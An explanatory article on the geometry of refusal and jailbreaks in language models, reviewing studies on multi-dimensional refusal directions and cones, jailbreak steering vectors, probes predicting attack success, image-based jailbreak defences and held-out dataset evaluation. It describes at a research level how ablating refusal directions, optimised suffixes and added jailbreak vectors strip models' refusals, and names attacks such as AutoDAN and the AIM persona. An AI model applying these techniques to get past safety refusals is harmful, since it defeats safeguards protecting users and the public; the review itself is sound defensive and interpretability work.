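A set of directions spans a subspace, which contains every vector that can be built by adding multiples of them. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. For two $k$-dimensional subspaces $S$ and $T$, the first principal angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any vector in $S$ and any vector in $T$. The second is the smallest angle between vectors that are perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to $\theta_k$. To compute them, put perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of $Q_S$ and $Q_T$. Then

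$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\big(Q_S^\top Q_T\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value. The angles depend only on the two subspaces and not on the vectors used to describe them, as *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026), a paper on numerical methods, points out.

Suppose activations have three coordinates and three researchers each compute two directions for the same concept:

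| Researcher | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

A's first direction has a cosine of 0 with B's first direction, and the same goes for their second directions, so the two sets of results look unrelated. But both pairs span the same plane, which contains every vector whose third coordinate is 0. Taking $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ as A's basis, and the same two vectors in reverse order as B's,

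$$Q_A^\top Q_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_A^\top Q_C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has singular values 1 and 1, so both principal angles between A's plane and B's are 0. The second has singular values 1 and 0, so A's plane and C's share a line but are otherwise perpendicular. A's first direction has a cosine of 0 with both B's first direction and C's, so comparing only the first directions can't distinguish the two cases.

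However, finding two perpendicular directions that each separate harmful from harmless prompts doesn't prove that the concept has two dimensions. If harmful prompts average $(3,3,0)$ and harmless ones $(0,0,0)$, A's first direction and B's first direction both score harmful prompts at 3 and harmless ones at 0. Yet the two averages differ only along $(1,1,0)$, which is 45 degrees from each. Ablation and steering provide better evidence that a concept has several dimensions.

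### How many directions does it take to control refusal?

The original refusal-direction study found that one direction per model was enough to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if adding and ablating a $t$-dimensional subspace both control it, control improves as the number of dimensions rises to $t$, and further dimensions add little. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, using three methods: singular vectors, principal components and cluster centres.

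For ordinary safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a single dimension gave nearly the full effect, but different single directions worked about equally well. The directions from all three methods controlled refusal in Qwen, and those from two did in Llama. The third method, principal components, failed in Llama, perhaps because it discards the average difference between the classes. So one direction can be enough to control refusal even if it isn't the only one that works.

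Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such alternatives directly. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it caused refusals, and ablating it stopped them without changing answers to harmless requests. The resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as those found by difference in means, which averages activations, or better. Ablating them also did about 40 percent less damage on average to scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

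They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. A concept cone with perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ as its edges is the set

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\},$$

in which every direction should control refusal. A cone is smaller than the subspace that its edges span, because it excludes negative coefficients, which could push the model away from refusing. Training alternated between two steps: improving the edges, along with random directions between them, on the three conditions, and making the edges perpendicular again.

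Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In a five-dimensional cone, any two edges have a cosine of 0. Two directions drawn uniformly at random from the cone have an expected cosine of about 0.70, since each coordinate averages 3/8 and $5 \times (3/8)^2 = 45/64$. Two estimates of a refusal direction could therefore have a cosine of about 0.70 without any change in the model.

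Not every direction in a large cone works well. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated 256 random directions from each cone, the weakest ones became much less effective as the number of dimensions rose. The decline was faster in small models. They suggest that larger models have room for more refusal directions because their residual streams are wider. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen has 5,120 coordinates, while the 1.5-billion-parameter one has 1,536. In the smallest Gemma, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

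### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Perpendicular directions can depend on each other, because later layers recompute one from what remains of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are independent if ablating one doesn't change how strongly activations point along the other, at any layer $l$:

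$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big).$$

Training with a penalty for violating this condition still produced several refusal directions per model. Each new direction tended to work less well than the last, but better than a random vector. In the smallest Gemma, the attack success rate rose steadily as more of these directions were ablated together, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't produce this gain. I think this is the strongest evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, because ablating extra copies of the same mechanism shouldn't have raised the success rate.

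An optimiser might also find directions that no real prompt affects. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions when added to a harmful prompt. The suffixes did suppress it, and they jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time. However, the researchers trained all their directions on target replies they had generated with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of reply.

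*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and in Qwen 3, a reasoning model, using a method that takes seconds. The paper leaves open how the subspaces found by different methods relate to each other. Principal angles would be a natural way to compare them.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests that are not harmful, such as incomplete questions or questions about things that do not exist. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or sensitive topics, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. One covers harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer,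 exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. Each direction came from at least 32 prompts that called for refusal and as many benign ones.

The cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The highest was between hate speech and help with crimes, but estimating the same direction twice from so few prompts could give a similar value. The lowest, between incomplete requests and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, is too low to be plausibly explained by sampling noise.

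Some of the spread probably comes from the datasets. Two of the eleven directions represent general safety refusals, one from WildGuardMix and one from CoCoNot, and their cosine similarity is only 0.66. The CoCoNot safety direction is more similar, at 0.72, to CoCoNot's direction for questions with no determinate answer.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for such differences by writing prompts in matched sets of four. For example, a model asked how to find someone's phone number should refuse for lack of knowledge if the person is fictional, and for safety if the person is real and private. Each of these two prompts had a closely worded control that the model should answer. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each that they had trained on both kinds of refusal. They kept the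 213 sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

Subtracting the controls' activations from the refusals' gave one direction for each of the two kinds of refusal. At the layer where these directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Many of the cosines in the eleven-way comparison were much lower, which suggests that differences in topic and wording had reduced them, although choosing the best layer also raised the cosines here.

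Son and colleagues then split each unit vector into a part along the bisector of the two directions and a perpendicular remainder. The shared part had length 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths equal $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ and $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, so they add no evidence beyond the cosine. Even perpendicular directions would have shared parts of length 0.71, so 0.92 indicates less similarity than it seems to.

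Their probes trained to distinguish safety refusals from the corresponding controls were 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 percent. The cosine between two directions can't show this asymmetry because it doesn't depend on their order. But accuracy depends on a probe's threshold as well as its direction, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the gap.

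Knowledge refusals and safety refusals separated most clearly along one specific direction in the last few layers. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two kinds of refusal favoured "presently" on the knowledge side and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

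Wang and colleagues found a sharper separation between safety refusals and instructed refusals. When they told models to refuse everything, ablating the safety-refusal subspace did little to stop the refusals. They also built subspaces for instructed refusal from pairs of replies to the same harmless question, one refusing and one answering, but even five dimensions gave no reliable control. Ablation had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusals but damaged the text. Instructed refusal doesn't necessarily need more than five dimensions, because they read the activations at the end of a finished reply, where the activations may reflect what the model has just written more than its decision to refuse.

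### Do the differences matter when steering?

Joad and colleagues found evidence for many directions, but they also found that most of them affect refusal similarly. They steered models along each of the eleven directions on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. Without steering, the models refused half the harmful prompts and half the benign ones. With strong steering, Gemma-2-9B refused 98 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 88 to 100 percent of the benign ones across the eleven directions. Llama-3.1-8B gave broadly similar results, although the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals of harmful prompts only to 65 percent. For most directions, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together in a similar way as steering grew stronger. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared one-dimensional control.

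The style of the refusal changed with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

One study compared eleven kinds of refusal using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each kind, it listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose firing best distinguished refusals from answers. At layer 20 of Gemma, 517 features were in all eleven lists, and only about 1,400 were in at least one. The directions for different kinds of refusal may therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features. However, the lists are long and may include many features that hardly distinguish refusals from answers.

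The ablation results fit the idea of a single control much less well. Ablating any of the seven directions for safety and for prompts that sound dangerous cut Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts from 50 percent to between 0 and 15 percent. Ablating any of the other four left those refusals at 34 to 45 percent but nearly eliminated refusals of benign prompts. Gemma's overall accuracy rose from 50 percent to about 70 percent in those four cases, so the choice of direction matters in practice, at least in this model. Strong steering hides these differences because every direction gets nearly the same score once a model refuses nearly everything. In Llama, ablating any one direction was not very effective, and the model still refused 35 to 64 percent of harmful prompts. Joad and colleagues suggest that Llama has redundant routes to refusal.

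### Is harmfulness close to one-dimensional?

The same question arises for harmfulness, which covers requests as different as racial abuse and tax fraud. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained one linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They read the outputs of the attention steps instead of the residual stream, because the probes worked better there. They then stacked the 55 weight vectors in a matrix and computed its effective rank, the smallest number of singular directions that account for a share $\tau$ of the total squared length:

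$$K = \min\Big\{m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2} \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the effective rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 probes had nearly the same direction in those layers.

This looks like strong evidence for a single harmfulness direction, but the design makes a low rank likely. Each probe compared ten harmful prompts with ten harmless ones from Alpaca. If every category has the same harmless baseline $\mu_0$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average over the categories, the difference for category $k$ is

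$$\mu_k - \mu_0 = (\bar\mu - \mu_0) + (\mu_k - \bar\mu).$$

The first term is the same for all 55 categories. Suppose it has length 5, and each category's own term has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. The shared direction then accounts for 25/26 of the squared length, or 96 percent, so the effective rank is 1 even if the categories' own terms spread over 54 dimensions. The shared term may also include anything else that distinguishes these harmful prompts from Alpaca. This example uses differences in means, but probes trained against a common baseline would have a similar problem.

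The rank also measures only how much the probes differ. If harmfulness were readable along a hundred directions but all 55 probes used the same one, the rank would still be 1. Shah and colleagues found evidence of this kind of redundancy when they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still highly accurate. Their directions were also nearly the same across categories, though less so than the original ones, and their effective rank was 1 at every layer only once $\tau$ was lowered to 0.84. Harmfulness is therefore readable along at least two perpendicular directions, which the categories mostly share.

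Ablating the whole subspace raised the share of safe replies to 100 harmful prompts from 89 to 91 percent, and ablating only its dominant direction gave the same figure. A change of two replies is too small to show much, though Shah and colleagues take the match as evidence that the subspace is nearly one-dimensional. Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of the AutoDAN attack from 94 to 50 percent. One direction can therefore be useful for control even if other directions also carry information about harmfulness.

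### Training can change the number of dimensions

The number of dimensions may also depend on how developers write the refusals in their training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Labunets took the activation of each harmful prompt, subtracted the average benign activation, and stacked the results as the rows of a matrix $M$. Its stable rank is

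$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank equals 1 if every row lies along the same line and $k$ if the squared length is divided equally among $k$ directions. Its inverse is the share of squared length along the top direction, so an effective rank of 1 at $\tau = 0.95$ means a stable rank of at most about 1.05. In OLMo, the refusal matrices had stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3.

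Labunets traces this concentration to the first word of the refusals. By the same gradient formula as for toxic tokens, training on a refusal that starts with token $r$ pushes the final activation towards that token's output vector $w_r$. If every refusal starts with "I", all the examples push towards the same vector. If the openings vary, they push in different directions. For the matrix that records only which token starts each refusal, the stable rank is exactly

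$$\mathrm{sr}(E_r) = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that start with token $k$. It is 1 if all the refusals start the same way and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. The activations have a much lower stable rank than this upper figure, because the model's predictions and its other layers also shape them.

To test the effect of training, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 percent of the questions. In copies trained on more varied openings, refusal activations had a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablating the difference-in-means direction removed fewer refusals. The same pattern appeared without fine-tuning when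 Labunets selected groups of harmful prompts whose refusals had more or less varied openings.

The fine-tuning experiment is a case study of one small model and used few prompts. Stable rank measures how concentrated the activations are, not how many directions cause refusal. But the experiment is good evidence that the dimension of refusal depends partly on training data. A single direction could capture most of the refusal activations in one model and far fewer in another, even if both models refuse reliably. Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions at once, so more varied refusals may be harder to ablate only when the attacker uses a single vector.

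## Do different kinds of jailbreak share one direction?

If a new kind of jailbreak moves a model's activations in the same direction as the old kinds, a detector or steering vector made from the old ones may still work on it. Two studies seem to disagree about how often this happens. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that subtracting a vector computed from one kind of jailbreak makes a model refuse nearly all the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that classifiers that accurately predict whether a jailbreak will succeed often fail on kinds missing from their training data.

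### A vector from one attack can stop the others

Ball and colleagues applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. For each type $j$, they ran $N = 282$ of the requests through a model with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the change in activation at the end of the instruction:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h(\text{request } i \text{ in jailbreak } j) - h(\text{request } i)\Big).$$

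Both prompts in a pair ask for the same thing, so the topic of the request should mostly cancel out. The average covers all pairs, including those where the jailbreak failed.

The main analysis used four chat models that many of these jailbreaks worked on: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. In each model, Ball and colleagues kept 12 to 14 effective jailbreak types and compared their vectors at a middle layer. All the cosines were positive, averaging 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. As controls, they computed one vector for translating the request into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and another for happy as opposed to sad statements. Both had lower cosines with the jailbreak vectors.

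The cosines probably overstate how much the attacks have in common, because every vector starts from the same plain requests. If $\mu_h$ is the mean activation of those requests, $\mu_j$ the mean for jailbreak $j$ and $\bar\mu$ the average over all the jailbreaks, then

$$v_j = (\bar\mu - \mu_h) + (\mu_j - \bar\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every jailbreak, like the shared baseline in the probes for 55 categories of harm. It includes any effect of surrounding a request with extra instructions, whether or not that effect helps the attack. The Italian prompts have no extra instructions, so they don't control for this effect.

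Steering gives better evidence. For each type, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful jailbreaks that they had not used to compute that type's vector. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and subtracted one of them at every token while the model ran. Averaged over the vectors, between 0.1 and 5 percent of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57 to 71 percent working, so the disruption from subtracting any vector explains only part of the drop. The vector for GCG, an attack that adds a suffix of gibberish, stopped every jailbreak in the test, including elaborate role-plays, on both Vicuna models and on Qwen.

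Vectors transferred much less well between some pairs of attacks. For example, one jailbreak asks for a Wikipedia article about the harmful topic, and another forbids punctuation and long words. In MPT, subtracting the vector for the Wikipedia jailbreak left 55 percent of the jailbreaks that forbid punctuation and long words working.

Adding the vectors instead of subtracting them made Vicuna 13B comply with 34 to 83 percent of plain harmful requests, compared with 3 percent for a random vector. Subtracting them restored refusal most fully in Qwen, but it also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points.

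### How much of the shared effect is lower perceived harm?

Ball and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks all make a request seem less harmful to the model. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, and computed a harmfulness direction from the pairs. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors had moderately negative cosine similarity with this direction. Requests with successful jailbreaks also had lower harmfulness scores at the end of the instruction than the same requests without a jailbreak.

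The size of the drop did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. The largest drops came from hiding the request among writing tasks or unrelated questions, but these attacks were not the most successful. On Qwen, a role-play as an "evil confidant" succeeded 96 percent of the time with a fairly small drop.

Part of the drop may also come from a weaker refusal signal, because activations at the end of the instruction can carry information about the coming refusal. Ball and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a harmfulness direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The drop was smaller in every model except MPT.

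They then ablated the harmfulness direction $u$ from each jailbreak vector and steered with what was left:

| Model | Jailbreaks still working after subtracting the full vector | After subtracting the remainder | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Among the first three models, removing the harmfulness component eliminated most of the vectors' advantage over a random vector on Vicuna and about half of it on Qwen. Lower perceived harm therefore seems to be an important part of what the vectors share in these models. On MPT, however, the vectors worked almost as well without the harmfulness component. Some other shared component must restore refusals in that model, unless the single direction $u$ failed to capture all of the model's harmfulness signal.

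Removing $u$ lowered the cosines between the jailbreak vectors only slightly, even though it greatly weakened their effect. The algebra shows why this is possible. If two vectors have a cosine of $c$ with each other and $-a$ with the harmfulness direction, then after the removal their cosine is

$$c' = \frac{c-a^2}{1-a^2}.$$

With $c = 0.6$ and $a = 0.4$, the new cosine is 0.52. So most of the similarity between two jailbreak vectors can lie in components that have little to do with refusal, which makes the cosine a poor measure of whether two attacks work the same way.

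### Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack

Kirch and colleagues made 10,800 prompts from 300 harmful requests, using each request as written and with each of 35 attack methods. They ran the prompts through five open models and used a language model to judge whether each reply was harmful. They then trained probes to predict that judgement from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could also pick up nonlinear patterns.

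When the training and test sets contained the same kinds of attack, the probes did well. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. The linear probes gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy on familiar attacks | Average accuracy on the attack left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% |
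| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 41% |

The nonlinear probes also did much worse on unfamiliar attacks, with averages between 48 and 76 percent. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. They add that universal features might still exist in a form their probes could not find.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because most attacks rarely succeed. Nearly every left-out set had 300 prompts, one for each request, so successes and failures were presumably not balanced. No attack succeeded more than 14 percent of the time on Llama 3.2 3B, so a classifier that always predicted failure would have been at least 86 percent accurate on that model. By comparison, 64 percent is very poor, but a misplaced threshold could be the cause. AUROC within each left-out attack would show whether it is, but Kirch and colleagues do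 not report it.

An earlier version of the study, by Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), balanced successes and failures within each left-out attack, though it covered only Gemma 7B. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 93 percent on familiar attacks to an average of 64 percent on unfamiliar ones, where guessing gives 50 percent. Unbalanced test sets are therefore not the only cause of the poor transfer, although a misplaced threshold could still account for some of it.

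High accuracy on familiar attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. On Ministral, a persona called AIM succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, while several attacks that encode the request in Base64 almost never worked. A probe trained on such a mixture could score well by detecting the type of attack and predicting the usual result for that type. This would not help with a type of attack that was missing from its training data.

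The same study contains evidence that a probe can influence behaviour even if it predicts badly. On 100 plain harmful requests, the five models complied 21 percent of the time on average. Pushing activations along the linear probe's direction raised this to 28 percent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 15 percent. With a nonlinear probe, the figures were 41 and 5 percent. Kirch and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the features behind successful jailbreaks are nonlinear. However, these probes used activations averaged over all layers. When they trained and applied probes at a single middle layer, the linear probe had the larger effect, with figures of 33 and 13 percent, compared with 22 and 16 percent for the nonlinear probe. The claim about nonlinear features therefore seems less well supported than the finding that predictions transfer badly.

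### When the disguise is an image

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can answer a request they would refuse as text alone if the user adds a picture. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a jailbreak direction $d$ from harmful prompts with pictures. They subtracted the mean activation of the prompts the model refused from the mean activation of those it answered, then scaled the difference to unit length.

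Their defence works as follows:

1. Run the prompt with and without the image, and call the difference between the two activations $\Delta h$.
2. Compute the part of the change that lies along the jailbreak direction, $s = d^\top \Delta h$.
3. If $s/\lVert \Delta h\rVert$ is above 0.2, subtract $s\,d$ from the activation before the model starts its reply.

To check whether the direction was specific to one dataset, Wei and colleagues estimated it separately from three collections of harmful prompts and used each version on all three. The figures are attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model:

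| Tested on | No defence | Direction from HADES | Direction from MM-SafetyBench | Direction from RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 84.9% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% | 20.5% | 20.2% |

On each test set, the other two directions gave success rates within 1.7 percentage points of the HADES direction's. Directions from individual categories of harm, such as violence or financial harm, also protected against the other categories, with average success rates within 1.8 points of the general direction's. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction had almost no effect, so the protection doesn't come from merely disturbing the activations.

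These comparisons vary the requests more than the attack, since all three collections pair openly harmful text with the same few types of image. Wei and colleagues varied the attack in a separate test, using the HADES direction against images that had been rotated, mirrored, encoded or optimised by gradient search, and against shuffled text and images. Attack success rates on LLaVA fell from 64–85 percent to 9–15 percent. The direction worked less well when the text was innocuous and only the image revealed the harmful intent. On the HADES version of those prompts, the success rate fell only from 67 percent to 35 percent.

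The direction also predicted success on other datasets. In the middle and late layers, it separated answered from refused prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 on all five sets that Wei and colleagues tried, including two where only the image carried the harmful intent. This result may differ from Kirch and colleagues' because images weaken refusal in roughly the same way each time, while the 35 text attacks do so in many ways. The defence covers only the effect of images, so the result doesn't show that text jailbreaks share this direction.

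Wei and colleagues also argue that the model recognises a jailbroken request as harmful but fails to refuse it, so the jailbreak doesn't hide the harm. One piece of evidence is that benign prompts, refused harmful prompts and answered harmful prompts form three separate groups in activation space. They also point out that many harmful replies contain safety warnings. This is rather weak evidence, because their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in ordinary instructions. The separation of the groups is better evidence, though it doesn't rule out that jailbreaks partly reduce how harmful the request seems to the model.

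### Why both results can hold

In the two text studies, Ball and colleagues tested whether subtracting a vector restores refusal, while Kirch and colleagues tested whether a probe can predict whether a jailbreak will work. Restoring refusal can be easy and predicting success hard if different attacks start from different features but all end up weakening the same refusal signal.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, one each for refusal, role-play and encoding. The model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 2, and a plain harmful request sits at $(4,0,0)$. A strong role-play attack adds $(-3,5,0)$ and a strong encoding attack adds $(-3,0,5)$. Weak versions of these attacks add a fifth as much and fail.

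Subtracting the role-play vector from a strong encoding attack gives

$$(1,0,5) - (-3,5,0) = (4,-5,5),$$

which the model refuses. The role-play part of the vector is irrelevant to the encoding attack, but it does no damage here. The cosine between the two attack vectors is only $9/34$, or about 0.26.

Now build a classifier from the role-play attacks alone. Subtracting the failed attack from the successful one gives the direction $(-2.4,4,0)$, and the threshold halfway between their scores is 6.72:

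| Attack | Activation | Result | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong role-play | (1, 5, 0) | succeeds | 17.6 | succeeds |
| Weak role-play | (3.4, 1, 0) | fails | −4.2 | fails |
| Strong encoding | (1, 0, 5) | succeeds | −2.4 | fails |
| Weak encoding | (3.4, 0, 1) | fails | −8.2 | fails |

Accuracy falls from 100 percent on role-play to 50 percent on encoding, even though both attacks work through the same refusal signal. The ranking of the two encoding attacks is still correct, but their scores differ by only 5.8. An unrelated difference of 1.5 along the role-play coordinate changes a score by 6, which could reverse the ranking. Variation of this kind could easily make the ranking wrong in a real model, which has thousands of coordinates.

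Detecting an attack is easier than predicting whether it will succeed, so a detector can work even where such predictions fail. *BASIS* (2026) tests detection of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model has to process. Probes trained on one of six types of injection in Qwen3-8B transferred to the other five. Their log-loss was typically 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.69 for giving every prompt a probability of one half. For vision-language models, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports average AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 for distinguishing attacks from safe inputs without training on specific attacks.

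There is also some direct evidence that the causes vary. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) used the same 10,800 prompts and looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a model refuse a particular successful jailbreak. At each step, they set one sparse autoencoder feature at one token to the value it had in the plain request that the model refused. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight such changes were enough on average. They counted a reply as a refusal if its first token matched that of the original refusal, which is only an approximate test.

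For one AutoDAN role-play about illegal firearms, two changes at layer 11 were enough: strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the attack's "Developer Mode" made the request look like ordinary programming. Across many jailbreaks, the changes in early layers fell mostly on the words of the request, while those in middle layers shifted towards the chat markers after it. This fits the idea that varied features of the request feed into a common signal near the start of the reply, but attention would carry information towards those markers anyway.

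### What would refute this explanation

If the explanation is right, a classifier in the probing study that reads only the shared refusal signal should rank successful prompts above failed ones within an attack it was not trained on. If the AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer and token up to the start of the reply, a shared final effect would be hard to defend. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends holding out whole attack templates and measuring detection only on prompts that led to harmful replies, because otherwise attacks that failed on their own can count as successes for the detector.

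The steering result needs a better control too. Ball and colleagues' dataset includes a version of one jailbreak with its instructions reversed, inviting the model to apologise and add disclaimers. It succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on all seven models in their study. If subtracting its vector stopped the other jailbreaks just as well, the transfer would come from something other than what makes jailbreaks succeed, such as the effect of wrapping a request in instructions. A test on harmless role-plays would also help, because subtracting a vector would stop every jailbreak if it made the model refuse everything.

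Chua and colleagues hypothesise that certain jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the harm signal remains. The most direct counterexample would be a successful attack that leaves this direction as active as it is on a plain harmful request, in the middle layers where steering restores refusals. Such an attack would have to work by a different mechanism.

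## Does a direction found on one set of prompts hold on others?

Probes are usually tested on new prompts from the same datasets they were trained on, and they nearly always do well. They often do much worse on prompts from an unfamiliar dataset, on translated prompts, or when the harmless prompts share a topic with the harmful ones. In each of these tests, the model stays the same and only the prompts change.

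### Leaving out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to make a model reveal a password. Fomin trained linear probes on the last token of the user's message and evaluated them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the prompts, trains on four fifths and tests on the rest, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

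| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leaving out whole datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gap as 8.0 to 16.5 points, depending on the model.

One likely reason for the gap is that six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. Any feature that identifies one of these datasets, such as the email layout in a collection of harmless office emails, therefore also predicts the label. A linear classifier using the same Llama activations identified the correct dataset 89 percent of the time.

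However, Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Of the 50 sparse autoencoder features with the largest weights in a Llama classifier, 14 depended heavily on a single dataset being in the training data. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. An accuracy gap of 12.5 points also remained on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, where the label can't be inferred from the dataset alone.

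Removing information about the datasets did not help either. When Fomin projected out the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for 16 random directions. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one collection of prompt injections but fell by 34 on another. The directions that distinguish datasets therefore seem to carry some of the information about attacks too. Six other standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points.

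Part of the gap in AUROC may come from pooling. A different classifier scores each left-out dataset, so the pooled AUROC compares malicious prompts scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another. If the classifiers' scales differ, the pooled AUROC falls even when each classifier would rank prompts well on its own. Pooling is hard to avoid because AUROC can't be computed on a dataset with only one label.

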